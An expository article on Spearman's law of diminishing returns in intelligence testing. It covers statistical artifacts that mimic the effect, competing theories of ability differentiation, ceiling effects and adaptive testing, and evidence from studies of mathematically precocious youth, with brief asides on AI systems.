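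Comparing high and low scorers produced a false weakening whenever the multipliers varied between people, whatever their distribution, but never when the researchers left the multipliers out. Newer studies look for three signs together: g is negatively skewed, the part of the scores that g doesn't explain varies more among able people, and the loadings fall as g rises. When most people had multipliers close to 1 and a few had much lower ones, all three appeared in 81% of 1,000 simulations. They never appeared together when the multipliers had a symmetrical distribution or were mostly low.

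However, the disturbance was large. In the version that imitated all three signs, the average person lost 10% of their score, or about 10 IQ points, and 13% of people lost more than a fifth. Examiners who test a norming sample in person would probably notice so many children doing so badly. Smaller disturbances would produce a smaller false effect. Sorjonen and Melin say only that disturbance may have contributed to some of the published findings.

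### Studying a narrow range of ability

Suppose that two tests, A and B, correlate at 0.70 in the whole population, with both scores in standard deviations. Differences on A then account for 0.49 of the variance in B (0.70 squared), and the remaining 0.51 is unrelated to A. Now take a group whose scores on A are only half as spread out. An extra point on A still goes with the same average gain on B, and the unrelated part is as large as before. But halving the spread divides the variance that A contributes by four, to 0.1225. The correlation in this group is therefore

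√(0.1225 / (0.1225 + 0.51)) = 0.44.

More generally, if r is the correlation in the population and u is the group's spread on A divided by the population's, the correlation in the group is ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²). The table applies this formula to groups that researchers might select by score on A, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| Group | Spread on test A | Correlation between A and B |
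|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Upper or lower half | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Top 2.3% | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Splitting a population at the median reduces the correlation by the same amount in both halves, so comparing them is still fair. A sample of top performers has no equally restricted group to compare it with. If a researcher compares the top 2.3% with everyone else, or with a published figure for the general population, the correlation appears to fall from 0.70 to 0.31 even though the relation between the abilities is the same throughout. That drop is larger than the real weakening in the German norming samples would cause.

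The usual correction for range restriction inverts this formula. It assumes that B rises with A in a straight line and that the part of B unrelated to A varies equally at every level of A. Spearman's law implies that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, so a corrected correlation can't settle whether the law holds.

Selection lowers the correlation even more when it uses the same scores that researchers later analyse. If a school admits the top 10% of applicants by their total on A and B, the correlation between the two tests falls from 0.70 to about −0.02 among those admitted. Applicants can make up for a lower score on one test with a higher score on the other, which cancels out the positive relation. *Spearman's "Law of Diminishing Returns" in samples of Dutch and immigrant children* (te Nijenhuis and Hartmann, 2006) describes forming high and low groups as a common problem in this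 research. Researchers can avoid most of this distortion by excluding the sorting test from the analysis.

Even a comparison of two halves can mislead if the sample is skewed. Korneev, Krichevets and Ushakov simulated 15,000 people whose abilities were equally related at every level, removed roughly the most able third, and split the other 10,000 at the median. The loading on g was 0.77 in the lower half and 0.38 in the upper half. These halves were roughly the bottom and middle thirds of the original population, and the bottom third of a normal distribution is more than twice as spread out as the middle third. The test scores of the remaining 10,000 had a skew of only about −0.22, which few researchers would find suspicious. Something similar could happen in a real study if the best students had gone to a more selective college.

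### Why the best at one thing is seldom the best at another

Exceptional people often seem lopsided. For example, a country's best mathematician is rarely its best writer. We should expect this even if the correlation between abilities is the same at every level, so it doesn't show that the correlation weakens at the top.

Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.8 throughout the population. People who are 3 standard deviations above the mean on the first will be, on average, 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the second. Out of a million people, about 1,350 are more than 3 standard deviations above the mean on the first ability, and about 8,200 are more than 2.4 above it on the second. So someone outstanding at one ability will typically be very good at the other, but several thousand more people will be ahead of them.

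Among people who score 3 on the first ability, scores on the second average 2.4, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A score of 3 on the second ability is therefore one of these smaller standard deviations above the average for this group, and about 16% of them reach it. The more exceptional people are on the first ability, the lower the chance that they are at least as exceptional on the second. The chance is 37% for someone 1 standard deviation above average on the first ability, 25% at 2, and about 6% at 4.75, roughly the level of the best person in a million.

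The same arithmetic applies to low scores. Someone 3 standard deviations below average on one ability will, on average, be 2.4 below on the other, so the worst performer on one test is rarely the worst on another. But Spearman's law predicts that profiles are more uneven at the top than at the bottom, so stories of lopsided geniuses are evidence for it only if people with equally extreme low scores have more even profiles.

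### What stricter studies rule out

Defenders of the law can reply that the effect persists in the more careful studies, including the German meta-analysis and the 33 methodologically sound reports that Breit and colleagues reviewed. These studies do avoid some of the problems, because curved models don't divide people into narrow groups, representative norming samples should include the most able people in their natural proportion, and adaptive tests make a ceiling less likely. Arden and Plomin removed skew from the overall scores before splitting their sample, so that skew can't explain the small differences they found.

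Curved models do not protect against uneven scales or unrepresentative samples. In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (2021), Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues fitted a curved model to simulated data with and without a real weakening. The table gives the range of estimates across four tests, with each kind of change estimated separately.

| Simulated data | Change in loadings as ability rises | Change in residual variance as ability rises |
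|---|---|---|
| Real weakening | −0.018 to −0.031 | +0.028 to +0.039 |
| No weakening, too many easy items | −0.018 to −0.046 | −0.100 to −0.112 |
| No weakening, most able people missing | −0.063 to −0.086 | −0.018 to −0.049 |
| Same sample, scores adjusted to a normal curve | −0.050 to −0.062 | +0.044 to +0.052 |

The loadings fall in every row, so a falling loading alone is little evidence that the weakening is real. Residual variance helps identify easy items, because it shrinks at the top when the scale squeezes high scores together and grows when the weakening is real. Sorjonen and colleagues suggest that ceilings produce the same pattern as easy items. Sorjonen and Melin describe an apparent example, in which Molenaar and colleagues studied 588 young Spanish adults and found some sign of falling loadings, but residual variance tended to shrink as g rose. Korneev and colleagues think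 an excess of easy items could explain that combination.

The last row of the table is more troubling because it involves a standard remedy for skew, adjusting scores to a normal curve. When the sample lacked its most able members, this adjustment produced the same pattern as a real weakening. Korneev and colleagues conclude in their other 2021 paper that conventional test scores probably can't distinguish a real weakening from this artifact.

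They had this problem with their own data, from about 11,000 applicants to Russian military colleges. Only 15% of the test items were hard enough that fewer than 40% of applicants solved them, and the raw scores showed the falling residual variance typical of easy tests. After they adjusted the scores to a normal curve, a smaller effect remained. It could be a real weakening, or it could have appeared because many of the strongest school-leavers had applied elsewhere.

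Requiring all the signs of a real weakening at once would be safer, but it could miss a real effect. Sorjonen and colleagues divided data on intelligence tests, reaction times, Olympic decathlons and incomes into 2,469 subsamples. They looked for two signs, negatively skewed general ability and residual variance that grows as ability rises. Both appeared together in only about 1.3% of cases, weighted by sample size, because the conditions that favour one tend to make the other less likely. A study that fails to find every sign is therefore weak evidence against the law.

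Study quality also leaves the question open. Korneev and colleagues point out that the trend in Blum and Holling's meta-analysis was clearest in studies whose methods were rated middling, whereas a real effect should be at least as clear in the best studies.

The German estimate of −0.046 comes from norming samples, so missing high scorers are unlikely to explain it. Uneven item difficulty is a more plausible explanation, because a moderate negative skew could account for much of the coefficient. To rule that out, researchers would have to check each subtest's skew and whether its residual variance grew or shrank as ability rose.

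## Why abilities might separate, and how far the trend can be extended

Uneven item difficulty could account for much of the German estimate, so theories of why abilities separate matter only if the weakening remains after correcting for it. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009), which analysed the American norming sample of the Woodcock–Johnson tests, which included 6,273 people aged 4 to 101. The study used Rasch-scaled scores, which account for the difficulty of each item, so a surplus of easy items should not distort the relation between ability and score. It estimated λ₂ for seven broad abilities, separately for schoolchildren, college students and other adults. All 21 estimates were negative, 11 of them significantly so, and scores did not pile up at the top of any scale.

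Rasch scaling assumes that the easy and hard items in a test draw on the same ability. Tucker-Drob acknowledges that if they don't, a false weakening could still appear.

### A shared supply or a shared bottleneck

Spearman proposed that all tasks use one supply of mental energy, and that each extra unit adds less to performance. If so, the influence of g should keep shrinking as ability rises, with no threshold at which the decline stops. This is hard to test because nobody has identified the energy. Reaction speed is one candidate, and Tucker-Drob describes a 2003 study in which Der and Deary used reaction times to predict reasoning scores. For simple reactions, the relation curved in the direction Spearman would expect, but for complex ones a straight line fit adequately.

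Fogarty and Stankov predicted that scores on harder tasks would correlate more strongly among able people. Such a result would count against Spearman's explanation. His theory does not depend on anything specific to brains, since any system could have a single resource with diminishing returns, but those returns may not diminish at the same rate as in humans.

Detterman's explanation is that a deficit in a central process limits performance on every task. Suppose that each of three tasks needs the central process and one specific process, and that performance equals the strength of the weaker of the two. A person with specific processes of strength 5, 7 and 9 and a central process of strength 3 scores 3 on every task. Raising the central process to 6 gives scores of 5, 6 and 6. Raising it to 10 gives 5, 7 and 9, and strengthening it further makes no difference.

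If this is right, the correlations should fall steeply at the bottom of the scale and then level off. Detterman and Daniel's own figures fit this pattern, with the largest drop between the two lowest groups and none between the two highest. Fogarty and Stankov repeat Stankov's 1983 point that high correlations at the very bottom are close to inevitable, because someone whose brain hardly functions will do badly at everything.

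However, Tucker-Drob got very similar results when he included only people within one standard deviation of average, few of whom are likely to have serious deficits. This is evidence against deficits being the whole explanation. The result fits better with the psychologist Mike Anderson's version, in which the speed of one basic mechanism limits every ability, but limits it less the faster the mechanism runs. Machines can have bottlenecks too. For example, a language model that could take in only a page of text would fail at every task with longer instructions, whatever its other abilities.

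### Several bottlenecks that overlap

In process overlap theory, there are several bottlenecks rather than one. Tests draw on overlapping sets of executive processes, which control attention, as well as on processes specific to their subject. The overlap makes the scores correlate, and according to Conway and colleagues, g is not itself an ability. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat IQ as an index of specific abilities. It would summarise those abilities without causing them, as a share index summarises prices.

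Kovacs has expressed the theory as an item response model with several abilities instead of one. His simulated data fit a general factor even though he put no general ability into them.

A simplified version shows why weaker performers would have more uniform scores. Suppose a correct answer requires both the executive and the specific processes to succeed, and their chances of success multiply. Consider a person whose verbal processes succeed on 90% of items and whose spatial processes succeed on 60%. If their executive processes succeed on 50% of items, they would score about 45% on verbal items and 30% on spatial ones. If their executive processes succeed on 98%, they would score about 88% and 59%, and the gap between the two scores nearly doubles.

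The chance of executive success depends on the items as well as on the person. Items that strained attention enough would bring the able person's 98% back down to 50%, and the gap would shrink again. In this version, g does not disappear at any particular level of ability. Able people's scores should correlate weakly on tests that demand little of their executive processes, and more strongly on tests that demand a lot. Equally low correlations on the demanding tests would count against the theory. Fogarty and Stankov's experiment with two simultaneous tasks came close to testing this and found what the theory predicts, but with only 25 able boys.

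A further difficulty is that measures of particular executive processes, such as suppressing a habitual response, often correlate only weakly with reasoning. A machine also might not have these human processes, but the multiplication would still apply to any system whose tasks share components that can fail.

### Abilities that help one another

In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed an explanation without any shared process. They adapted equations that biologists use for species in an ecosystem. Each ability grows towards a limit and helps the others to grow. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Ability xᵢ grows at the rate

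aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ.

Here aᵢ sets the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

If each of 16 abilities has a K of 3 and every pair has an M of 0.05, each ability reaches 12 instead of the 3 it would reach without mutual help, because 3 + (15 × 0.05 × 12) = 12. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose limits for different abilities were unrelated. The abilities did not correlate without mutual help, but with an M of 0.05 they correlated at about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data.

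This theory, called mutualism, explains g better than it explains why g weakens. In the simulations, the general factor strengthened and then weakened as people developed, and it peaked later in the less able group. Comparing high and low scorers would therefore give different results at different ages. But once growth stops, the abilities are linear functions of the limits. If, as in the basic model, the limits are normally distributed and M is the same for everyone, the correlations are the same at every level of ability. Yet *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* reports especially large effects in young adults, whose abilities have mostly finished growing. If people differed in M, those with more mutual help would end up abler and with more closely correlated abilities, which is the opposite of Spearman's law.

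Training that greatly improved one ability and left the others unchanged would be the clearest evidence against mutualism. The theory also implies that correlations rise early in life, but the evidence for this is mixed. Van der Maas and colleagues cite low correlations among infants, but Petrova reports that in the German Wechsler samples g weakened from early childhood until about age eight, then strengthened until early adulthood. The limits in the model are mainly biological, such as the speed of neurons, but abilities could help each other in any learner that finds one skill easier after acquiring another.

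### Investment in chosen fields

Deary and colleagues, who studied the Irish schoolchildren, compared intelligence to income. Poor households spend most of their money on the same necessities, while rich ones can spend it on almost anything. Similarly, able people have more freedom to develop whatever interests them, so their abilities diverge. If that is the reason, the correlations between abilities should weaken most at high ability in subjects people choose to pursue, and only slightly in very young children and on tasks nobody practises.

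Bardach and colleagues provide some support. In their American data, the loading of mathematics scores on a factor specific to mathematics rose from about zero at the start of kindergarten to 0.41 in fourth grade, and reading followed a similar path. Loadings on g hardly changed in either subject. But the largest rise in a specific loading, from 0.08 to 0.54, was for repeating numbers backwards, which few children practise. In reading, λ₂ went from −0.146 in first grade to almost zero by fifth grade, even though children had had four more years to pursue or neglect reading.

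Another result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which specific abilities matter more as g rises. *Cognitive ability differentiation*, as *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* describes it, implies that the part of a score g doesn't explain varies more among people with higher g. Bardach and colleagues' coefficients suggest the opposite. In fifth-grade science, one standard deviation of science-specific ability adds 0.56 to the score of a child one standard deviation below average in g, but only 0.24 to the score of a child one standard deviation above. The contribution of specific ability also shrinks with higher g in mathematics, reading and card sorting, and grows only in repeating numbers backwards.

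Bardach and colleagues favour the interpretation that specific skills partly make up for lower general ability. Another interpretation is that the tests squeeze high scores together, which would shrink the influence of both g and specific ability. This is most likely in science, because every child got the same 20 science questions, whereas the mathematics and reading tests had a second stage matched to the child's level.

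The investment explanation depends more on facts about human life than the other explanations do. People have limited time, and becoming an expert at chess leaves less of it for the violin. Developers can train one AI system on both, though budgets and priorities limit them too.

### The puzzle of growing up

If high performance in itself made abilities separate, they should separate as children grow. By Tucker-Drob's estimates, the average 11-year-old scores about 35 points higher in reasoning than the average six-year-old, which is about two and a half times the standard deviation among children of the same age. Yet none of the seven loadings on g fell significantly with age among schoolchildren, and two rose.

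So the weakening seems to depend on how people compare with others their age, not on their absolute performance. Tucker-Drob suggests that the demands on children grow with their abilities, which leaves them no surplus ability to specialise with, but he calls this purely speculative. This finding is a problem for theories based on a shared supply or bottleneck. It is also a reason not to assume that a machine's abilities will separate just because it outperforms people.

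### Extending the line

If a loading of 0.70 fell by 0.046 for every standard deviation of ability, it would reach zero about 15 standard deviations above average (0.70/0.046 = 15.2). But if 0.046 is the weight on g², as in the earlier calculations, the slope falls twice as fast, by 0.092 per standard deviation, and reaches zero at 7.6. Beyond that point expected scores decline, and at 15.2 a person's expected score is the same as an average person's.

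The confidence interval for the German estimate of the zero point runs from 5.5 to 12.5. If g is normally distributed, only about one person in 70 trillion would be above 7.6. The highest scorer among the 42,207 children in those samples would probably be at about 4.

Estimates for separate abilities vary even more. The table shows where the slope reaches zero according to Tucker-Drob's coefficients, in standard deviations above average.

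| Ability | Schoolchildren | Adults not in education |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Processing speed | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Short-term memory | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Auditory processing | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Long-term retrieval | 16.5 | 9.4 |
| Visual–spatial thinking | 31.9 | 4.5 |

Taken literally, the equation implies that among adults more than 1.6 standard deviations above average, about 5% of the population, those with more g know less. This is much more likely to be a flaw in the fitted curve than a real pattern. Tucker-Drob warns that such equations can fit well within the range of the data and still be unsuitable for extending beyond it.

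Other curves would fit ordinary data about as well. The next table compares a slope that falls linearly, one that falls by a constant proportion (about 12%) per standard deviation, and one that stops falling at 2 standard deviations, roughly as a central bottleneck would imply.

| Standard deviations from average | Straight line | Constant proportion | Stops falling at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
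| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 15.2 | −0.70 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

The three curves hardly differ between −2 and 2 standard deviations, where about 95% of people are, so more data from ordinary test-takers would not settle which is right. By 7.6, g has no influence under the first curve and three-quarters of its average influence under the third.

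The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought that g breaks down altogether at around four standard deviations above the mean, according to *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* (2026). None of the three curves reaches zero at that level. But only about one person in 30,000 is that able, so the norming samples can't be used to confirm or refute his claim.

### Why standard deviations do not carry over to machines

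A standard deviation measures how much the members of a particular group differ, so its size depends on the group. Tucker-Drob set the standard deviation of g to 1 in each of his samples. On the same knowledge scale, one standard deviation of g went with 11 points of knowledge among schoolchildren and 25 among adults. He warned against comparing the coefficients between samples, because the adults probably varied more than the schoolchildren. A claim that an AI system is "eight standard deviations above average" would therefore depend on which people were in the comparison, and would also assume that human differences in g describe the system at all.

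Item difficulty gives a more stable unit. On the Woodcock–Johnson scale, someone ten points above an item's difficulty has a 75% chance of answering it correctly, whoever else takes the test. An AI system could have a score on such a scale if the items measured the same ability in machines as in people, and if items that are harder for people were also harder for machines. Measuring how closely different abilities correlate among AI systems would still require comparing the systems with one another. Krakauer did this and found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived.

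## How tests of highly able people run out of room, and the remedies

A scale of item difficulty can compare people of very different abilities only if each person answers some questions near their own level. Test-makers have tried several ways to measure people who are too able for ordinary tests. A long study of gifted American children provides evidence that the differences in ability that ordinary tests miss are important in later life.

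### How much one question reveals

In the Rasch model, the information that an item provides about a test-taker is p(1 − p), where p is that person's chance of answering correctly. The same expression gives the rate at which the expected score on the item rises with ability, and the variance that luck adds to the score. On n items of equal difficulty, an extra unit of ability therefore adds about np(1 − p) points, while luck typically moves the score by √(np(1 − p)) points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the standard error, the typical size of the mistake in an estimate of ability:

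standard error = 1 / √(np(1 − p)).

An item provides the most information, 0.25, when the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Twenty such items provide a total of 5, so the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. If the 20 items are 3 units too easy, the chance of a correct answer is about 95% and the standard error rises to 1.05.

| How far the items are below the test-taker's ability | Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Standard error from 20 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.45 |
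|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.45 | 20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.69 | 48 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 1.05 | 111 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1.68 | 283 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 2.74 | 752 |

Adding easy items helps, but it takes a lot of them. Measuring ability as precisely as 20 well-matched items do takes 111 items that are 3 units too easy, or 752 that are 5 units too easy. The formula understates the problem on short tests. On 20 items that are 3 units too easy, about 38% of test-takers would get full marks, and a perfect score sets only a lower limit on ability.

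Items that are 3 units too hard are as uninformative as items that are 3 units too easy, even if nobody guesses. A fixed test that suits the most able people therefore measures everyone else poorly.

### Slips and wrong answer keys

Easy items also magnify the effect of mistakes that have nothing to do with ability. Suppose a test has 100 items of difficulty 0, and one of them has a wrong answer marked as correct. Someone of ability 0 had an even chance on that item, so they lose half a point on average, and their estimated ability falls by only 0.02. Someone of ability 5 loses almost a whole point from an expected score of 99.3, and their estimated ability falls from 5 to 4.1.

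A longer test doesn't solve this, because if 1% of the answer key is wrong, the estimate for the abler person settles on 4.1 as items are added. Everyone takes the same faulty test, so the error may not change their order much, but it distorts any comparison with a fixed standard or another test. Test-makers can often find a wrong key by looking for items that strong test-takers miss as often as weak ones. This is harder for the most difficult items, because the few people who know the right answer look like people who got it wrong.

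Careless slips have a similar effect. If people slip on 2% of the items they would otherwise get right, someone of ability 5 looks like someone of ability 3.6, while someone of ability 0 hardly changes. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* describes a 2007 simulation by Jian, Dai and Peng, in which able people's occasional errors on easy items caused relatively large biases. The four-parameter model reduces these biases by capping the chance of a correct answer slightly below 1. Without its allowances for guessing and for differences in how sharply items separate people, it is

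p = d / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))),

where d might be 0.98. Under this model, an able person's miss on an easy item is probably a slip, so it barely lowers their estimate. But the model can't supply the information that easy items lack.

### Adaptive tests

After each answer in an adaptive test, a computer updates its estimate of the person's ability and picks the most informative remaining item. In the Rasch model, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. Once the test has found the right level, 20 items give a standard error of about 0.45 for both strong and average test-takers. Both groups get about half their questions wrong, so the score has to depend on the difficulty of the items as well as the number of correct answers.

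If an able person slips on early items, a computerized adaptive test can give them a run of easy ones, which provide little evidence to correct the low estimate of their ability. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* reports a 2009 study by Rulison and Loken, who found that when able students missed the first two items, the test recovered faster with the four-parameter model and weaker starting assumptions about ability.

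The scale depends on the difficulty of each item, which test-makers estimate from earlier test-takers' answers. The formula for the standard error also applies to these estimates, with n as the number of people who tried the item. If 1,000 people of ability 5 try an item of difficulty 5, the standard error of its difficulty is 0.06. If 1,000 people of ability 0 try it, only about seven will solve it, and the standard error is 0.39. The estimate is even less precise if the item has four answer options, because about 250 people would guess correctly. That number would typically vary by 14 through chance, which is twice the number who would solve the item without guessing.

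Test-makers need very able people to calibrate very hard items, and such people are scarce. Scores above the level of the hardest items that a reasonable number of people have solved are extrapolations. An adaptive test also has a ceiling, because once someone has answered its hardest items, only easier ones are left.

### Raising the top score without adding questions

Norms are the tables that convert a raw score, such as the number of correct answers, into a score relative to other people of the same age. On the Wechsler children's scale, subtest scores have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and they ordinarily stop at 19. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) raised the maximum to 28 for subtests and 210 for composite scores such as IQ, without adding any questions. Children whose raw scores are higher than a 19 requires now get credit for the difference.

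This helps younger children most, because they have more questions left above the old maximum. A child who has just turned six gets a 19 in arithmetic for 20 or 21 raw points and a 28 for 33 or 34. A child who has just turned 11 needs 31 points for a 19 and gets only a 22 for a perfect 34. A single point can also change the score a lot. In Matrix Reasoning, a subtest of visual patterns, the same 11-year-old gets an 18 for 28 points and a 21 for 29, so one more correct puzzle raises the score by a full standard deviation.

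The scale is based on the norming sample of 2,200 children and the assumption that scores follow a normal curve. Only 16 of the children had any composite score of 150 or more. On a normal curve, about one child in 20 million would have an IQ of 180, and about one in nine trillion, far more people than have ever lived, would have an IQ of 210. Scores this high are extrapolated from the curve rather than based on comparisons with actual children.

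Raiford and colleagues tried the new norms on 108 highly gifted children. About 43% gained IQ points. The average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3, but the highest IQ rose from 156 to 162, and the highest verbal score from 155 to 180. The researchers concluded that the norms separate highly gifted children better. The scores did spread out, but raising the maximum possible score almost guarantees that. The evidence would be stronger if the extra points predicted the children's results on a harder test. No child in the group had an IQ above 162, so the study doesn't test the norms for IQs between 162 and 210.

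### Tests for one person in a million

Ronald Hoeflin wrote the Mega Test to measure IQs that only one person in a million has. Its questions are very hard and have no time limit, and people took it unsupervised and mailed in their answers. In *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming*, Hoeflin (1998) says he based the norms on 222 SAT scores that participants had reported. These gave him a line from 4 correct answers (IQ 120) to 39 (IQ 168). Above that he had to extrapolate, and he was inclined to move the one-in-a-million mark from 43 correct answers to 46. Someone with 44 correct answers would then fall below the mark because Hoeflin had changed his extrapolation.

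His hard questions may well separate people whom ordinary tests cannot, but his conversion of scores to rarity is weak. The SAT has its own ceiling, and 222 people are far too few. Even if all of them had been drawn at random from the top 1% of the population, there would have been only about a 2% chance that they included anyone at the one-in-a-million level.

They were also volunteers who reported their own scores. Wikipedia's article on the Mega Society, a club for people with extremely high scores, quotes a review that accuses Hoeflin of "overinterpreting the weak data of a self-selected sample". On a page of the society's own, the maker of a similar test wrote that it was stretching things considerably to call both men's tests accurate at or just below their ceilings.

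### Giving children a test for older students

A simpler remedy is above-level testing, in which examiners give gifted children an existing test for older people instead of extending a children's test upward. The psychologist Julian Stanley used it when he founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes how children who scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school achievement test could take the SAT at about 12 or 13, four or five years earlier than usual. Their scores, which had crowded together at the top of the school test, spread out on the SAT as widely as those of ordinary high-school students.

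The SAT's scale is based on the scores of large numbers of older students, so a 12-year-old's score of 700 in mathematics requires no extrapolation of the scale. However, the study's estimate that about one child in 10,000 achieves such a score at that age inevitably depends on few children. Extrapolation of the scale begins only at the top of the SAT, which a few participants reached even at this age.

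The SAT may not measure the same thing at both ages. Most of the children had not studied algebra formally, and Lubinski and Benbow think the mathematics section therefore tested their reasoning more than it tests older students'. If so, a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old with the same score have different mixes of reasoning and knowledge, and the SAT is better for comparing gifted children with one another than with high-school students.

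### Differences within the top 1%

The study has followed more than 5,000 people, including a group of graduate students who joined as adults. Following them lets researchers check whether the differences found by above-level testing mattered in practice. Each of the first three groups of children had a higher entry requirement than the one before, and a larger share of the abler groups earned doctorates, counting medical and law degrees.

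| Level required by about age 13 | Average SAT mathematics score, boys | Average SAT mathematics score, girls | Doctorate by age 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 537 | 505 | about 25% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 567 | 519 | just over 30% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics | 729 | 732 | just over 50% |

Lubinski and Benbow put the rate for the United States at 1%. But the three groups joined in different years and came from different parts of the country, which could explain some of the gap between them. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) therefore compared the top and bottom quarters by mathematics score within the first two groups, separately for each sex. The top quarter averaged 620 and the bottom quarter 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter had done better on every measure: doctorates, doctorates in science and technology, income, patents, and tenure at the 50 highest-ranked American universities.

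Both quarters scored close to the SAT's ceiling by high school. An admissions officer who saw only those scores would have seen little difference between them, yet their careers later differed. Similar near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that people are about equally able.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, report a similar result for more than 2,300 participants, whom they ranked by combined mathematics and verbal scores. They add that ability differences still mattered in a 2008 study that accounted for people's education level and the calibre of their university. They conclude that there is no threshold above which extra ability stops mattering. The evidence supports this for the range they studied, but it doesn't show that ability alone caused the differences. High scores also gave participants access to fast-paced summer courses, which may have contributed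 to their later success.

They also say that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%, since IQs there run from about 137 to beyond 200. This is true of points on the scale but misleading about the people, because on a normal curve half of the top 1% are within about four IQ points of the cut-off and almost nobody is above 180. The people above 180 may differ enormously, but there are too few of them to measure those differences well.

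Ability scores also left much unexplained among the most able people. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13 with 586 graduate students at leading American science and engineering departments. By their mid-30s, the two groups had been similarly successful in winning academic posts at top universities, but 26.6% of the graduate students held patents, compared with 14.5% of the early high scorers. Among the high scorers who had qualified through mathematics, the figure was still only 19.0%. The graduate students had already chosen careers in which patents are common, so interests and choice of field matter as well.

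Talent searches only find the children who take part, so the study's sample leaves out others. The developmental psychologist Dona Matthews told Nature (2016) that an emphasis on predicting who will rise to the top risks undervaluing the many children these tests miss. The study therefore provides better evidence about differences among the children it found than about how many others there were.

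### Why a total can hide what matters

Two 13-year-olds might both score 1,200 on the SAT, one with 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal reasoning and the other with the reverse, but their later achievements are likely to be in different fields. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes the main evidence, a study by Park, Lubinski and Benbow of 2,409 people who had been in the top 1% at age 13. Over 25 years they earned 817 patents and published 93 books. Those relatively stronger in mathematics achieved more in science and technology, and those relatively stronger in verbal ability achieved more in the humanities.

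Ability level still mattered within a field. Eighteen participants got tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at top-50 universities. At 13 they had averaged 697 on the SAT mathematics section, and none had scored below 580.

The pattern appeared in two separate samples of people in the top 1 in 10,000. Lubinski and Benbow describe a 2016 comparison of 320 participants in their own study with 259 from a talent search at Duke University. In both samples, people with literary achievements tended to be stronger verbally, and people with scientific achievements tended to be stronger in mathematics. Because the Duke sample came from a different programme, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of how Lubinski and Benbow's study recruited children.

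If the children had taken these tests at the usual age, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum on every test. Educators have sometimes taken such flat profiles to mean that gifted students are equally good at everything and could succeed in any field, an idea known as multipotentiality. Lubinski and Benbow argue that this is an illusion created by low ceilings. A ceiling can make people's profiles look more even while also lowering the correlations between tests, and those lower correlations look like ability differentiation.

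People who are outstanding at one ability tend to be less exceptional at others, even if the correlation between abilities is the same at every level, so the uneven profiles are not evidence that abilities separate at the top. Some children in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics had verbal scores near the cut-off for the top 1%, which is about the average verbal score we would expect for such children if the correlation were 0.6 at every level.

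*Cognitive Profile of Intellectually Gifted Adults* (2019) found that 130 gifted people had larger gaps between their abilities than people of average intelligence did. The same caution applies to this result and to the 108 children who took the Wechsler test. With extended norms, the children averaged 143.5 in verbal comprehension but only 112.9 in processing speed. If psychologists had selected them mainly for their verbal ability, their other scores would naturally be lower. Whatever the cause, their average IQ of 136.3 describes both abilities poorly, and a gifted programme that admits children by total score may turn away some with exceptional verbal ability because they work slowly.

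The usefulness of a profile depends on which abilities it covers. In the late 1970s, 563 participants in Stanley's study also took tests of spatial ability intended for high-school seniors. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a publication in science, medicine or the humanities and related fields. Their SAT scores at 13 explained 10.5% of the variance in which kind of achievement they had, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. Most of the variance remained unexplained, which is unsurprising for a prediction made 35 years ahead from a few hours of testing.

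Later follow-ups have tracked participants to age 50. In a 2019 study, 12% of 677 participants had become eminent in their careers, and SAT scores and values questionnaires from age 13 together helped distinguish eminence in science from eminence in the humanities or elsewhere. This result is weaker evidence for ability profiles alone because it combines abilities with values. The newest studies that Lubinski (2026) lists cover other topics, such as whether success harms people's well-being, how they have arranged their lives, and what they think of their schooling.

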